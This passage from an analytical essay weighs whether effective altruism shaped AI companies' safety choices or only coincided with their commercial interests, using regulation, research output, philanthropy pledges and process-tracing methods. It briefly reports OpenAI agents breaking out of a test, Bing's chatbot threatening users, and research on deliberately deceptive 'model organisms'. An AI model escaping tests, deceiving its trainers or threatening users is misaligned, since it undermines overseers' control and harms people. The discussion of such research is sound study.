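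The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups. Yandle saw stricter rules for new firms than for old ones as a sign of bootleggers, and SB 53 is stricter for the old ones. The exemption is a weaker answer for large rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety protocols by 2024, so a law that made protocols compulsory required little new work from them and more from a large competitor without one. Compulsory testing before release would also be a greater burden for a company that publishes its models' weights, because it can't correct a fault afterwards.

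Commercial interest in closed models does not explain everything OpenAI and Anthropic ask for, however. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both warn policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that both stand to gain if the government scrutinises those models. Yet in Massachusetts they backed different bills. Anthropic endorsed one that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that failed to comply, while OpenAI endorsed one without these provisions. Anthropic may have expected to pass the tests more cheaply than its rivals, or it may have wanted them for their own sake.

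### Which safety research pays

Delaney and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to compare companies' safety work with their commercial interests. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic. For each topic, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations, or make its products more useful.

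Four topics accounted for 69 of the papers:

- 31 were on better ways to train models with human feedback. This began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much more helpful.
- 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's weights how it reasons.
- 10 were on robustness, or how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs. Customers need it before they can trust a model with important work.
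- 9 were on tests for dangerous abilities, which governments increasingly require.

Research with less commercial value was rare. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the risks of many AI systems interacting, two on designs that would be safe from the start, and one on "model organisms", small models that researchers make deceptive to study deception. A company gains little from work on model organisms, and evidence that its models can deceive might bring new regulation or help someone sue it. The team expected companies to go on neglecting all three topics unless governments or philanthropists paid for the research.

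The pattern fits the incentives view, with some reservations. Delaney and colleagues judged the incentives themselves, without a numerical scale, and knew how many papers each topic had. Companies may also have kept some of their research unpublished. Interpretability fits less well because its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic produced most of the papers on it, which Delaney and colleagues suggest might reflect the company's own values and history. They also note that Anthropic researchers pioneered the work on model organisms. But they left company values out of the analysis, partly because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topics. Their study can therefore show that most safety research is compatible with profit, but it cannot establish that companies do the research for that reason.

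### What would count against the incentives view

Yandle wrote in 1999 that once someone has explained his theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another economist with long experience in government, calls the pattern universal. Because almost every rule that people defend on moral grounds also makes money for somebody, finding that somebody profits is weak evidence that the moral reasons had no effect.

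The incentives view as a whole has the same weakness, because its proponents can explain opposite decisions equally easily. If a company withholds a model, they can say it is protecting its sales, and if it publishes the model, they can say it is winning goodwill or undercutting a rival. Executives' warnings of catastrophe can count as advertising, and their silence as an effort to calm investors. Even a decision that loses money can count as an investment in reputation if nobody specifies when it should return a profit.

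Holders of the view can avoid this only by saying in advance which acts they would accept as evidence against it and how soon a sacrifice must bring a return. Their own reasoning suggests some candidates. A company that cares only about profit should stop guarding a model that no longer earns anything, unless the weights still contain useful trade secrets. It should not turn away paying customers year after year without winning others by doing so, or lobby for a rule that costs it more than it costs its competitors. When money is short, it should first cut research that neither improves its products nor impresses outsiders.

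## The case that the movement sped AI up, or was absorbed by the industry

Some critics argue that effective altruism sped AI up, whereas most people who argue about the movement and profit assume that if it had any effect on AI companies, it made them more careful. These critics say that people who feared advanced AI did much of the work that made it powerful and profitable. Others say the industry now influences the movement, rather than the reverse, through jobs, grants and shares. Many critics of both kinds belong to the AI-safety community and are complaining about friends and former colleagues.

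### Safety projects that became products

In *Gods and Demons*, Karen Hao writes that OpenAI's research on scaling laws, learning from human feedback, and code generation began as safety work and later helped make the company a commercial success. Many of the safety staff came to feel that Sam Altman had taken their work and turned it against its purpose.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its amount of training data, computing power and number of weights. They are power laws, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the model's prediction error by roughly the same percentage if data and model size keep pace. A company can use them to estimate how good a much larger model will be before paying to train it. Dario Amodei's teams at OpenAI worked out these laws for language models. Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Amodei, who all later co-founded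 Anthropic, published the results with colleagues in January 2020.

The safety purpose was indirect. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model capable of "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", on which his staff could test ways of making AI do what people want. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, he also argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, to give itself time to make them safe before anyone caught up. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach.

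Others would probably have found the laws soon, since researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in 2017. But some large companies hesitated to spend heavily on scaling. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged the company to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers. DeepMind moved earlier, partly because Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved there from OpenAI, circulated a memo in favour of scaling. Safety researchers therefore seem to have sped up investment in scaling more than the discovery of the laws.

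Learning from human feedback has the clearest history, because one of its inventors wrote an account of it. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) recalls that he first wrote about the idea in 2015 and took it up at OpenAI in 2017. He considered starting with artificial feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people. Irving then assembled a larger team that applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left, and his team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the work of adding it to products.

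Christiano wanted the method as a foundation to build on. He expected it to fail once AI systems did things that people could not easily judge, and he had ideas for fixing that, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But most researchers thought that training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. He had to show that the simple version worked before anyone would help with the difficult one.

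Code generation is the weakest of Hao's examples, because she gives no details in that chapter about who started it or which safety problem it was meant to solve. It also had the most obvious commercial appeal. Programmers are expensive, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, owned GitHub, where programmers keep much of the world's public code. Someone would have built a coding assistant soon after language models became good enough to write programs.

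### Days or years

Christiano's "wild" guess is that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress over those years by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought human feedback mattered little to revenue at the time, because companies could get nearly as far by training a model to imitate good examples. As human feedback became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody else would develop it.

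A critic replied below the post that this was hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier. The critic thought human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had brought about $10 billion in extra investment into AI. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, no other leading laboratory had built its own system for training with human feedback, which suggested that others were not about to do so.

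Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good the models already were. He said people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. In the comments, the critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that and guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought the money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as average AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Multiplying Christiano's figure by three to five gives roughly three to ten weeks.

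The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users, as a natural experiment. Another forum user guessed that Microsoft had trained it to imitate good conversations. If that guess is right, the threats showed that imitation was not good enough for a commercial product, which would be strong evidence that human feedback mattered.

Each of these estimates removes one part of OpenAI's work and leaves most of it in place. Christiano assumes that GPT-4 would have woken the public up anyway, but GPT-4 belonged to a series of models that Amodei's team had done much to enlarge. To measure the whole AI-safety community's effect, one would have to remove the scaling work, the feedback work and Irving's memo together. If Hao is right that companies and investors elsewhere did not put unlimited sums into scaling until after ChatGPT, the combined effect might be a year or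 more. On the other hand, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and Alec Radford built the first GPT at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to safety. Altman and Ilya Sutskever also wanted to scale up. Without its safety staff, OpenAI would probably still have reached something like ChatGPT, but later, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much later.

Critics reply that if others would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work did as little for safety as it did for commerce. He answers that most of science consists of making things happen sooner, and that this still matters. But the commercial effect also came sooner, and that matters too, so he needs to show that the safety benefit of those extra days or weeks was larger.

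### Warnings that attracted builders

People who warned about powerful AI also told ambitious readers that it was possible and that whoever built it would decide the future. Elon Musk concluded from this that he should help found OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist writer, had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

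Altman may have enjoyed saying this to a man who considered OpenAI a threat to humanity, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI began. His remark is stronger evidence of influence by rationalists than by effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, cannot have inspired OpenAI, because it made AI a major priority in May 2016, five months after OpenAI was founded.

Anthropic is a better example for critics of the movement. In 2022 Amodei said the company had to build models close to the state of the art to study their dangers, but should not race ahead or stir up excitement. By October 2026 its position had changed. As Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

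Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and done similar work there, so not all of their work at Anthropic was an addition to the race. But the company may have added the work of some of its other staff. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* says that dozens of people at Anthropic work on making its models more capable because they believe the world is better off with Anthropic at the front, and that they would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin does not say how he counted them. If he is right, though, the usual reply that another company would have hired them fails.

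### The argument for cautious people at the front

The best reply to the acceleration view is that safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems. Christiano expects the great majority of useful safety work to come from studying models that are close to dangerous, since only those models will show the failures that matter, such as deceiving the people who train them. He also thinks that holding back useful techniques would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, so that investment and AI capabilities would later rise more suddenly and leave less time to react. This argument depends on how well people use the earlier warning, and a reader objected that the same techniques would also help reckless developers.

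Amodei's position, as Hao describes it, is to accelerate the development of AI while restraining its adoption. This requires a developer to build a lead and then use it to be cautious rather than to increase sales, which competition makes difficult. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the initial training of models. Sharma and Monalisa report in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that he thought neither company was acting responsibly, and that some researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his concern. On his account, a careful company can see that moving quickly is dangerous and still refuse to slow down because its competitors won't.

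Cautious employees can also put pressure on a company from inside, as they did in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the White House. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* treats the letter as part of a campaign the movement planned, and shows that the two non-profits that helped organise it had ties to effective altruist donors. Those ties do not show that the signatories were insincere. They were asking the government to restrict their own employers, and the request would have carried less authority from people who had gone to work elsewhere.

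### A movement that depends on the industry

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead. The closeness involves jobs, grants and money, but his complaint about handing over the future is about the movement's ideas, since a philosopher might accept that outcome without owning shares in an AI company.

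Members who take jobs at a company become tied to it by their careers and friendships as well as their pay. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked since 2019, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. A commenter on the post argued that it will rarely be obvious whether a decision endangers humanity, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are so unclear, which is why society prefers that powerful people not have extreme conflicts of interest.

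Anthropic also encourages new staff to commit some of their shares to charity, according to Shultz (2026) in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, writes that one former employee remembers an interviewer asking whether he would give away two thirds of his shares, and that he did not know whether the job depended on his answer. The more the company is worth, the more good employees who give their shares can do. Stock, a philosopher, thinks utilitarians are especially good at persuading themselves that what benefits them also benefits everyone.

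The most serious worry about grants concerns the organisations that are supposed to check AI companies' work. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and recommended that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. The reviewers were to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviewing. Even without being threatened, a non-profit that expects money from Anthropic's staff might avoid conclusions that would put those donations at risk.

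Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, says this is already happening. She has accused Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't settle whether she is right, because a funder with no connection to Anthropic might also decide that street protests and calls for a pause don't work. It is also hard to find an observer outside this network. Transformer, for example, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

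### How much money, and who can take it back

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, and estimates of the pledge's worth have risen with the company's valuation. Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026. By 26 October it was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the price of the stock market offering in November, it was worth $112 billion.

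*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the founders' pledges, a company fund and a donation scheme for employees. The table shows the value of each at the closing share price on 23 November 2026. The founders' and employees' figures were adjusted from estimates at slightly different prices.

| Source of money | Approximate value | What commits the giver |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Nothing in law; Anthropic's prospectus calls them voluntary and revocable |
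| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but it owns the fund and has announced no timetable for spending |
| Employees' pledges | $21 billion | The terms of a company scheme; a gift is final once the shares reach a charity |
| Anthropic's match of employees' pledges | $49 billion | The same scheme, which gives three shares for one to longer-serving staff and one for one to newer staff |

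Even a final gift can take years to reach a working charity. Many employees will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which are accounts held by a charity that makes grants on the donor's recommendation. These funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year. Anthropic's own fund is a company, so it also doesn't have to make the minimum payments or file the public tax returns that American law requires of a foundation. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that this structure leaves decisions with Anthropic and makes transparency voluntary.

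The sums are very large by the movement's standards. Six grantmakers aligned with it gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, according to *Misanthropic Altruism*. If employees' pledges and the company's match were paid out evenly over 20 years, and a third of the money went to the movement's causes, those causes would receive nearly $1.2 billion a year from this source alone. Wolfolds warns that non-profits tend to redesign their programmes to suit "where the money is".

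Very little of this money has moved yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to part with all of theirs. Any effect Anthropic's share wealth has already had on the movement has therefore come mostly from people expecting it. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, told other effective altruists that their donations would do more good before the new money arrived, and said he would probably adjust his own giving. This shows that people plan around the money, but not that anyone has gone easier on Anthropic because of it.

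### Replies from within the movement

Some of the movement's best-known organisations do criticise Anthropic. In late 2026 Rob Wiblin attacked a federal AI bill that the company had quietly circulated. He did so in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service. Under the draft, the government could stop the training of a model only by proving to one court in Washington that a risk was imminent, and the order would lapse after 45 days. States would lose the power to halt a dangerous model. Wiblin called for more employees to object loudly, and sometimes to resign. He thinks this pressure works because companies are afraid that their staff will come to see them as the villains.

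Ordinary members also object to the idea that they belong to the industry. When a campaigner wrote in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* that trying to persuade effective altruists was a waste of time, a member replied that he had given $30,000 to PauseAI. Another reply cited a survey in which only 5% of the forum's users wanted to accelerate AI. Opinions on a forum do not decide where large grants go, but they make it hard to argue that the industry has won over ordinary members.

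In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, proposes that it expand its work on AI and try to make the whole transition to advanced AI go well. This would include studying how AI could concentrate power in a few people's hands, research that could embarrass the companies whose employees may soon fund it. The movement's defenders point out that it has no leader who could hand it over to an industry. That also means no one could refuse tainted money on its behalf or impose rules on conflicts of interest.

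The movement was also interested in Anthropic's founders, and the founders in charity, before they became wealthy. Kaplan recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which causes could do the most good, and Amodei was involved with the charity evaluator GiveWell from 2008. The absorption view could still be right, because people can sincerely hold a belief for years and then interpret it in a way that suits their employer.

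### Which side moved first

Dated statements can help show which way influence runs. If a company drops a commitment and the movement's organisations then stop asking for it, without any new evidence, the company has probably influenced them. If the organisations publicly change their minds first, the influence may run the other way. But an event that affects both can produce either sequence. Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and Amodei came out in favour of slowing development that September, but both followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic has agreed to little on its own beyond letting in outside evaluators, and would slow down only if the whole industry did.

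Karnofsky's career shows why it matters when someone adopted a view. He directed the movement's largest funder and now works for Anthropic. In 2026 he argued for safety measures that "don't slow them down", meaning the companies. If he had argued this before he joined, Anthropic hired someone who already held that view. If he began afterwards, the job may have changed his mind, although the evidence about AI also changed in those years.

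Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. 80,000 Hours would give up more by advising its readers not to work at Anthropic than by criticising the company on a podcast. Once Anthropic employees can give their shares away in 2027, observers will be able to compare the budgets of groups that demand binding limits on AI companies with those of groups whose tests the companies can use as they please. If the groups demanding limits fall behind mainly among donors who own Anthropic shares, while other donors continue to support them, owning the shares is the most likely explanation for the difference.

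## How to tell a movement's influence from a coincidence with profit

A company might employ many effective altruists and keep its best model private, a choice that is also profitable. The movement's counterfactual influence on that choice is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done if the movement had not existed. If the company would have kept the model private anyway, the movement did not influence the choice, however sincerely its members argued for it.

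Many philosophers define a cause much as David Lewis did in 1973, as something that makes "a difference from what would have happened without it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). Effective altruists judge their own work by this standard. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, gives the example of Alice, whose research grant may achieve little if ten other teams are pursuing the same idea, because one of them might have found her results anyway. People who worry about AI risk still argue about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI because its effect depends on who would have paid instead.

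Estimates of the movement's influence also depend on how many people one imagines removing. Suppose a committee votes 5–2 to withhold a model, and all five in the majority belong to the movement. If an opponent had replaced any one of them, the vote would still have been 4–3, so no single member made a difference, although the five together did. Similarly, imagining a world without effective altruism but with the rest of the AI-safety community will probably suggest a smaller effect than imagining a world without either, because rationalists would have given many of the same warnings.

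### Whether, when and how

A movement can affect when or how a company does something, even if the company would have done it anyway. Suppose safety staff persuade a company to stop publishing its models in its third year, and that it would otherwise have stopped in its fifth, when it began to sell access. The staff brought the change forward by two years. Or suppose the company would have stopped in its third year anyway, but the staff persuaded it to let outside researchers test the models. Then the staff changed only how it happened. Anyone who checks only whether the models ended up private will miss both effects.

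The timing and manner of an event can also help to identify its cause. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang 2026) argues that different causes can produce the same general outcome, but that the details of the outcome usually depend on the cause. One of its examples is the Soviet Union's decision not to use force in Eastern Europe in 1989. Scholars have attributed this decision to declining Soviet power, changes in the ruling coalition, and lessons that leaders drew from their failed war in Afghanistan. The political scientist Andrew Bennett favoured the last explanation, partly because Soviet policy changed at about the time leaders would have absorbed those lessons.

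An AI company that fears misuse should be most reluctant to publish the models that could do the most harm, while one that wants to protect its revenue should be most reluctant to publish the models that sell best. These are usually the same models, so a company's motive is easier to infer from whether it publishes a dangerous model with few customers or a harmless one with many.

### Four ways to mistake the cause

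Suppose a company's head of safety and head of sales can each veto the publication of a model. Both do, one because criminals might misuse it and the other because the company would lose revenue. The decision is overdetermined, meaning that either veto alone would have kept the model private. Crediting only profit is as misleading as crediting only the movement, because removing either one would not have changed the decision.

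Now suppose the head of safety objects on Monday, and the head of sales, who had planned to object on Wednesday, hears that the matter is settled and never writes her memo. The company's files will contain only a safety argument. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2004) describes a related case in which a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the major because he has the higher rank, but they would have advanced without him. A company can likewise withhold a model out of real concern for safety when it would have withheld the model anyway, so even conclusive proof of its motive would not prove that the motive made a difference.

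Selection can be mistaken for influence when effective altruists join a company because it is already cautious. Suppose a company with no ties to the movement announces that it will never publish its weights. Over the next two years, a hundred effective altruists join because they approve of the policy. A visitor in the third year finds a cautious company full of effective altruists and wrongly concludes that they made it cautious.

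A common cause can also make one event look like the cause of another. A barometer falls before a storm, but low air pressure causes both. Suppose a research group demonstrates a surprisingly capable model in the spring. In the summer, donors alarmed by the demonstration give more money to AI-safety groups. In the autumn, a company keeps its next model private because it has realised how valuable such models are. The donations came before the company's decision, but they need not have affected it.

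A movement can also change what is profitable. If it persuades scarce engineers to refuse jobs at careless companies, a manager who cares only about money has a reason to be careful. The manager's motive is commercial, as the incentives view says, but the movement has still changed how the company acts. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, points out that explanations in social science very rarely exclude one another. She reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, a confrontation between Britain and France in 1898, and showed that researchers can draw new and sometimes contradictory conclusions from the same evidence once they stop assuming that only one explanation can be right.

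### Process tracing

Political scientists face these problems whenever they study a war or a reform that happened only once. One of their methods is process tracing, which tests rival explanations of a single event by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test in 1997. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts them by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive, and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The table gives invented examples for the claim that the movement changed a company's decision about a model.

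| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes slightly more plausible | It becomes slightly less plausible | The head of policy attends the movement's conferences |
| Hoop | It stays in contention | It is out | Someone who took part in the decision had met the movement's ideas beforehand |
| Smoking gun | It is confirmed | It becomes somewhat weaker | Minutes show a majority for publication until an adviser from the movement changed two votes |
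| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed and its rivals are out | It is out | A standing order sets out what the company will do if that adviser raises no objection: "publish" passes, "withhold" fails |

Companies seldom write orders like the one in the last row, and single tests of that strength are rare in any field, but combining weaker tests can sometimes achieve the same result. Collier illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer, John Straker. Only a member of Straker's household could have drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry. This confirms that the plot began in the household and rules out the main suspect, an outsider. Straker could not have shattered his own skull, which leaves the horse. Several weaker clues suggest that it kicked him when he tried to injure it.

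Ruling out explanations one by one works only if the true explanation is among those considered. Anyone who studies an AI company therefore has to consider lawsuits, national security and the founders' temperaments as well as profit and effective altruism.

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) consider the four categories unnecessary because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They measure it by dividing the probability of the evidence under one explanation by its probability under another. Their example is a 2005 Chilean reform in which the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that benefited the rich. Fairfield had argued that the opposition gave way because the president publicly linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Members of the governing coalition told her that they had considered abolishing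 the subsidy several times before but gave up each time because the right resisted.

Fairfield and Charman judge that this testimony favours her explanation by about 1,000 to 1 over the theory that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus, since the same institutions had produced no consensus earlier. But it favours her explanation by only 2 to 1 over the theory that the subsidy had become less valuable to the right's wealthy supporters. Testing an explanation against a vague alternative such as "something else caused it" is therefore a mistake, because evidence that counts strongly against one rival may hardly affect another.

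They also recommend treating the fact that a particular person made a statement as the evidence, and asking what that person would have said if the explanation were false. Chilean officials had a reason to credit the president's appeal even if it had achieved nothing, because doing so made the government look good. An AI executive who calls a model too dangerous to publish may have a similar reason to say so.

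### A worked example

Suppose a company has withheld a model. Let M be the hypothesis that it would have published the model without the movement, and C the hypothesis that it would have withheld it anyway. Exactly one of these is true, even if safety and profit both played a part in the decision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives:

odds on M after the evidence = odds on M before it × (probability of the evidence if M is true ÷ probability of the evidence if C is true)

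The calculation below starts at even odds and uses illustrative probabilities. It treats the pieces of evidence as independent, so learning one does not change the probabilities of the others.

| Evidence | Probability if M | Probability if C | Ratio | Odds on M so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company withholds the model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| It gives safety as the reason in public | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
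| Its leaders gave a safety reason in private, before they had a product | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 7.5 to 1 |
| A rival without ties to the movement also withholds | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 3.2 to 1 |

Odds of 3.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 76% (3.2 divided by 4.2). The withholding itself doesn't change the odds, because it is certain under both hypotheses, though it is the fact that people on each side cite most often. The public statement has little effect, since a company with purely commercial motives would often say the same thing. The private reason counts for much more because the leaders had no customers to impress or sales to protect when they gave it. The rival's behaviour counts against M because it suggests that ordinary business conditions are enough to make a company withhold a model.

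The result depends heavily on how likely an early private safety reason is under C. The figure of 0.1 rests on the assumption that companies that would have withheld their models anyway seldom worried about safety so early. But C also covers companies whose founders feared AI before they had heard of the movement, and companies that were sincerely worried but would later have withheld their models for money. In these companies, an early private safety reason might be as likely as under M, at 0.5. If they make up half of the cases under C, the probability under C is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.3. The ratio then falls from 5 to 1.7, and the final probability of M falls from 76% to about 52%, which is almost the same as its starting value.

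Treating the pieces of evidence as independent also overstates the support for M. Leaders who gave a safety reason in private would probably repeat it in public under either hypothesis. If the probability of the public statement, given the private one, is 0.95 under M and 0.9 under C, the public statement adds almost no evidence, and the probability of M falls from 76% to 69%. The result also depends on the starting odds. With the figures in the table, someone who began by thinking C four times as likely as M would end at 45% for M, while someone who began by thinking M four times as likely would end at 93%.

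None of these results is close to proof. Fairfield and Charman suggest calling evidence decisive when it favours one explanation by about 1,000 to 1. Reaching that ratio from 3.2 to 1 would take four more independent discoveries as strong as the private reason. Four memos by the same author would not be enough, because they would not be independent of each other.

They also warn that no clear procedure exists for turning interviews and documents into probabilities, so a precise-looking number can rest on a vague judgement. The method is also laborious. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases too. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) answers later doubts and takes a more favourable view of what the method can do. In a dispute like the one over effective altruism, the method is probably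 most useful for showing people where they disagree. Two people who agree on every row of the table except the private reason, for example, would know to look next for evidence of where the founders got their fear of AI and what they would have done without it.

### Comparisons, changes, costs and predictions

A single company's documents rarely show what it would have done in other circumstances, so it helps to compare it with companies that faced them. If companies without ties to the movement make the same choices at the same stage of growth, the movement probably mattered less. Wang doubts that researchers can often find cases similar enough for this, since some other relevant difference is likely to remain. The problem is serious in AI, where only a few companies build the leading models and they make money in different ways. For example, a company that relies on advertising loses less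 by giving a model away than one that relies on selling access.

Comparing a company with its own past removes some of these differences. Suppose a company published 80% of its models before several effective altruists joined its leadership and 20% afterwards, a fall of 60 percentage points. Over the same years, a similar company without such ties went from 80% to 50%. Something that affected both, such as rising costs, probably explains 30 points of the first company's fall. The other 30 points are a reasonable estimate of the new leaders' effect if the two companies' publication rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if the first company hired those leaders because it had already decided to become more secretive. Researchers can therefore check whether the plans are older than the appointments, and whether the policy changed back when the same people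 left.

A decision that costs a company money is stronger evidence of a movement's influence than one that earns it money, but it should be judged by the cost managers expected at the time. They may have expected a delay to lose money even if it later brought good publicity, or expected it to cost nothing even if it proved expensive. A sacrifice of $10 million is also weaker evidence when the company has billions in revenue. Even a large, deliberate sacrifice shows only that the company had some motive besides profit, not that the motive came from effective altruism.

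If both sides state their predictions in advance, neither can claim afterwards that its view explains whatever happened. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish its next model, and a rival has just published one as good. Supporters of the influence view put the chance that the company will withhold its model at 80%, while supporters of the incentives view put it at 30%. If the company withholds the model, the odds move towards the influence view by a factor of 2.7 (80 divided by 30). If it publishes, they move towards the incentives view by a factor of 3.5 (70 divided by 20).

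### What research on other movements has found

Management scholars have asked for decades whether boycotts, protests and shareholder campaigns change what companies do. In *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behavior*, Davis, King and Soule ask whether movements improve companies' conduct or only prompt public relations that have little to do with the business, which is much the same question as in the debate over effective altruism. Their review of 20 years of research did not reach an agreed conclusion. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016), a study of campaigns against companies in the 1990s, found that movements matter in several ways, depending on the circumstances.

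Most of this research concerns campaigns with a target, a demand and a starting date. Davis and Kim distinguish movements that pressure organisations from those that form inside them and those that create new organisations or industries. When 20,000 Google employees walked out in November 2018, researchers could at least compare the company's policies before and after the protest. Effective altruists have more often worked by taking jobs, giving money and founding organisations, and an employee who wins an argument in a meeting may leave no public trace.

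Selection bias is also a problem in this field. *Good Firms, Good Targets* questions the usual assumption that activists directly cause companies to behave more responsibly. Activists may choose to target companies that already have a good reputation to lose. A researcher who then finds more responsible behaviour among the targets could credit the activists with behaviour that began before they got involved.

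One way to separate a movement's influence from a coincidence with profit is to match each company with a similar one and follow both over several years. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* uses this method to study companies that activists challenge repeatedly. It argues that such companies first respond defensively, by setting up procedures for handling social issues and showing that they behave properly. These procedures give independent monitors more power and make the company easier to hold to account. Companies with these procedures later became more receptive to activist shareholders than matched companies without them.

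This finding makes it harder to separate real influence from mere language. An AI company might hire a safety team to reassure customers, with no intention of letting it block anything. But the team will write policies, recruit people who take those policies seriously and create expectations among outsiders, and a few years later the company may find it awkward to overrule the team. Commercial incentives could therefore explain why the company hired the team, even if the movement's influence explains what the team eventually did.

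Influence can also spread to companies that the movement never approached. The management researcher McDonnell (2021) cites work on campaigns against sweatshops, which found that concessions won through confrontation were less likely to lead other organisations to reform voluntarily. She suggests that collaboration may be better at changing a whole industry, though it risks the activists' reputation. Effective altruists have mostly collaborated with AI companies. If their ideas spread from those companies to competitors, the competitors no longer show what companies do without the movement's influence. A rival might withhold its models because a company with ties to the movement had made this seem normal, and the last row of the worked example would then wrongly count against M.

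### Four questions for the evidence

Four questions follow from these tests.

1. What did people inside a company write about releasing its models, and when did they write it? OpenAI's documents from 2015 onwards are especially useful because the earliest of them date from before it had anything to sell.
2. What do companies without ties to the movement do with their models? The best comparisons are with companies that depend on selling access, and with the same company before and after its business changed.
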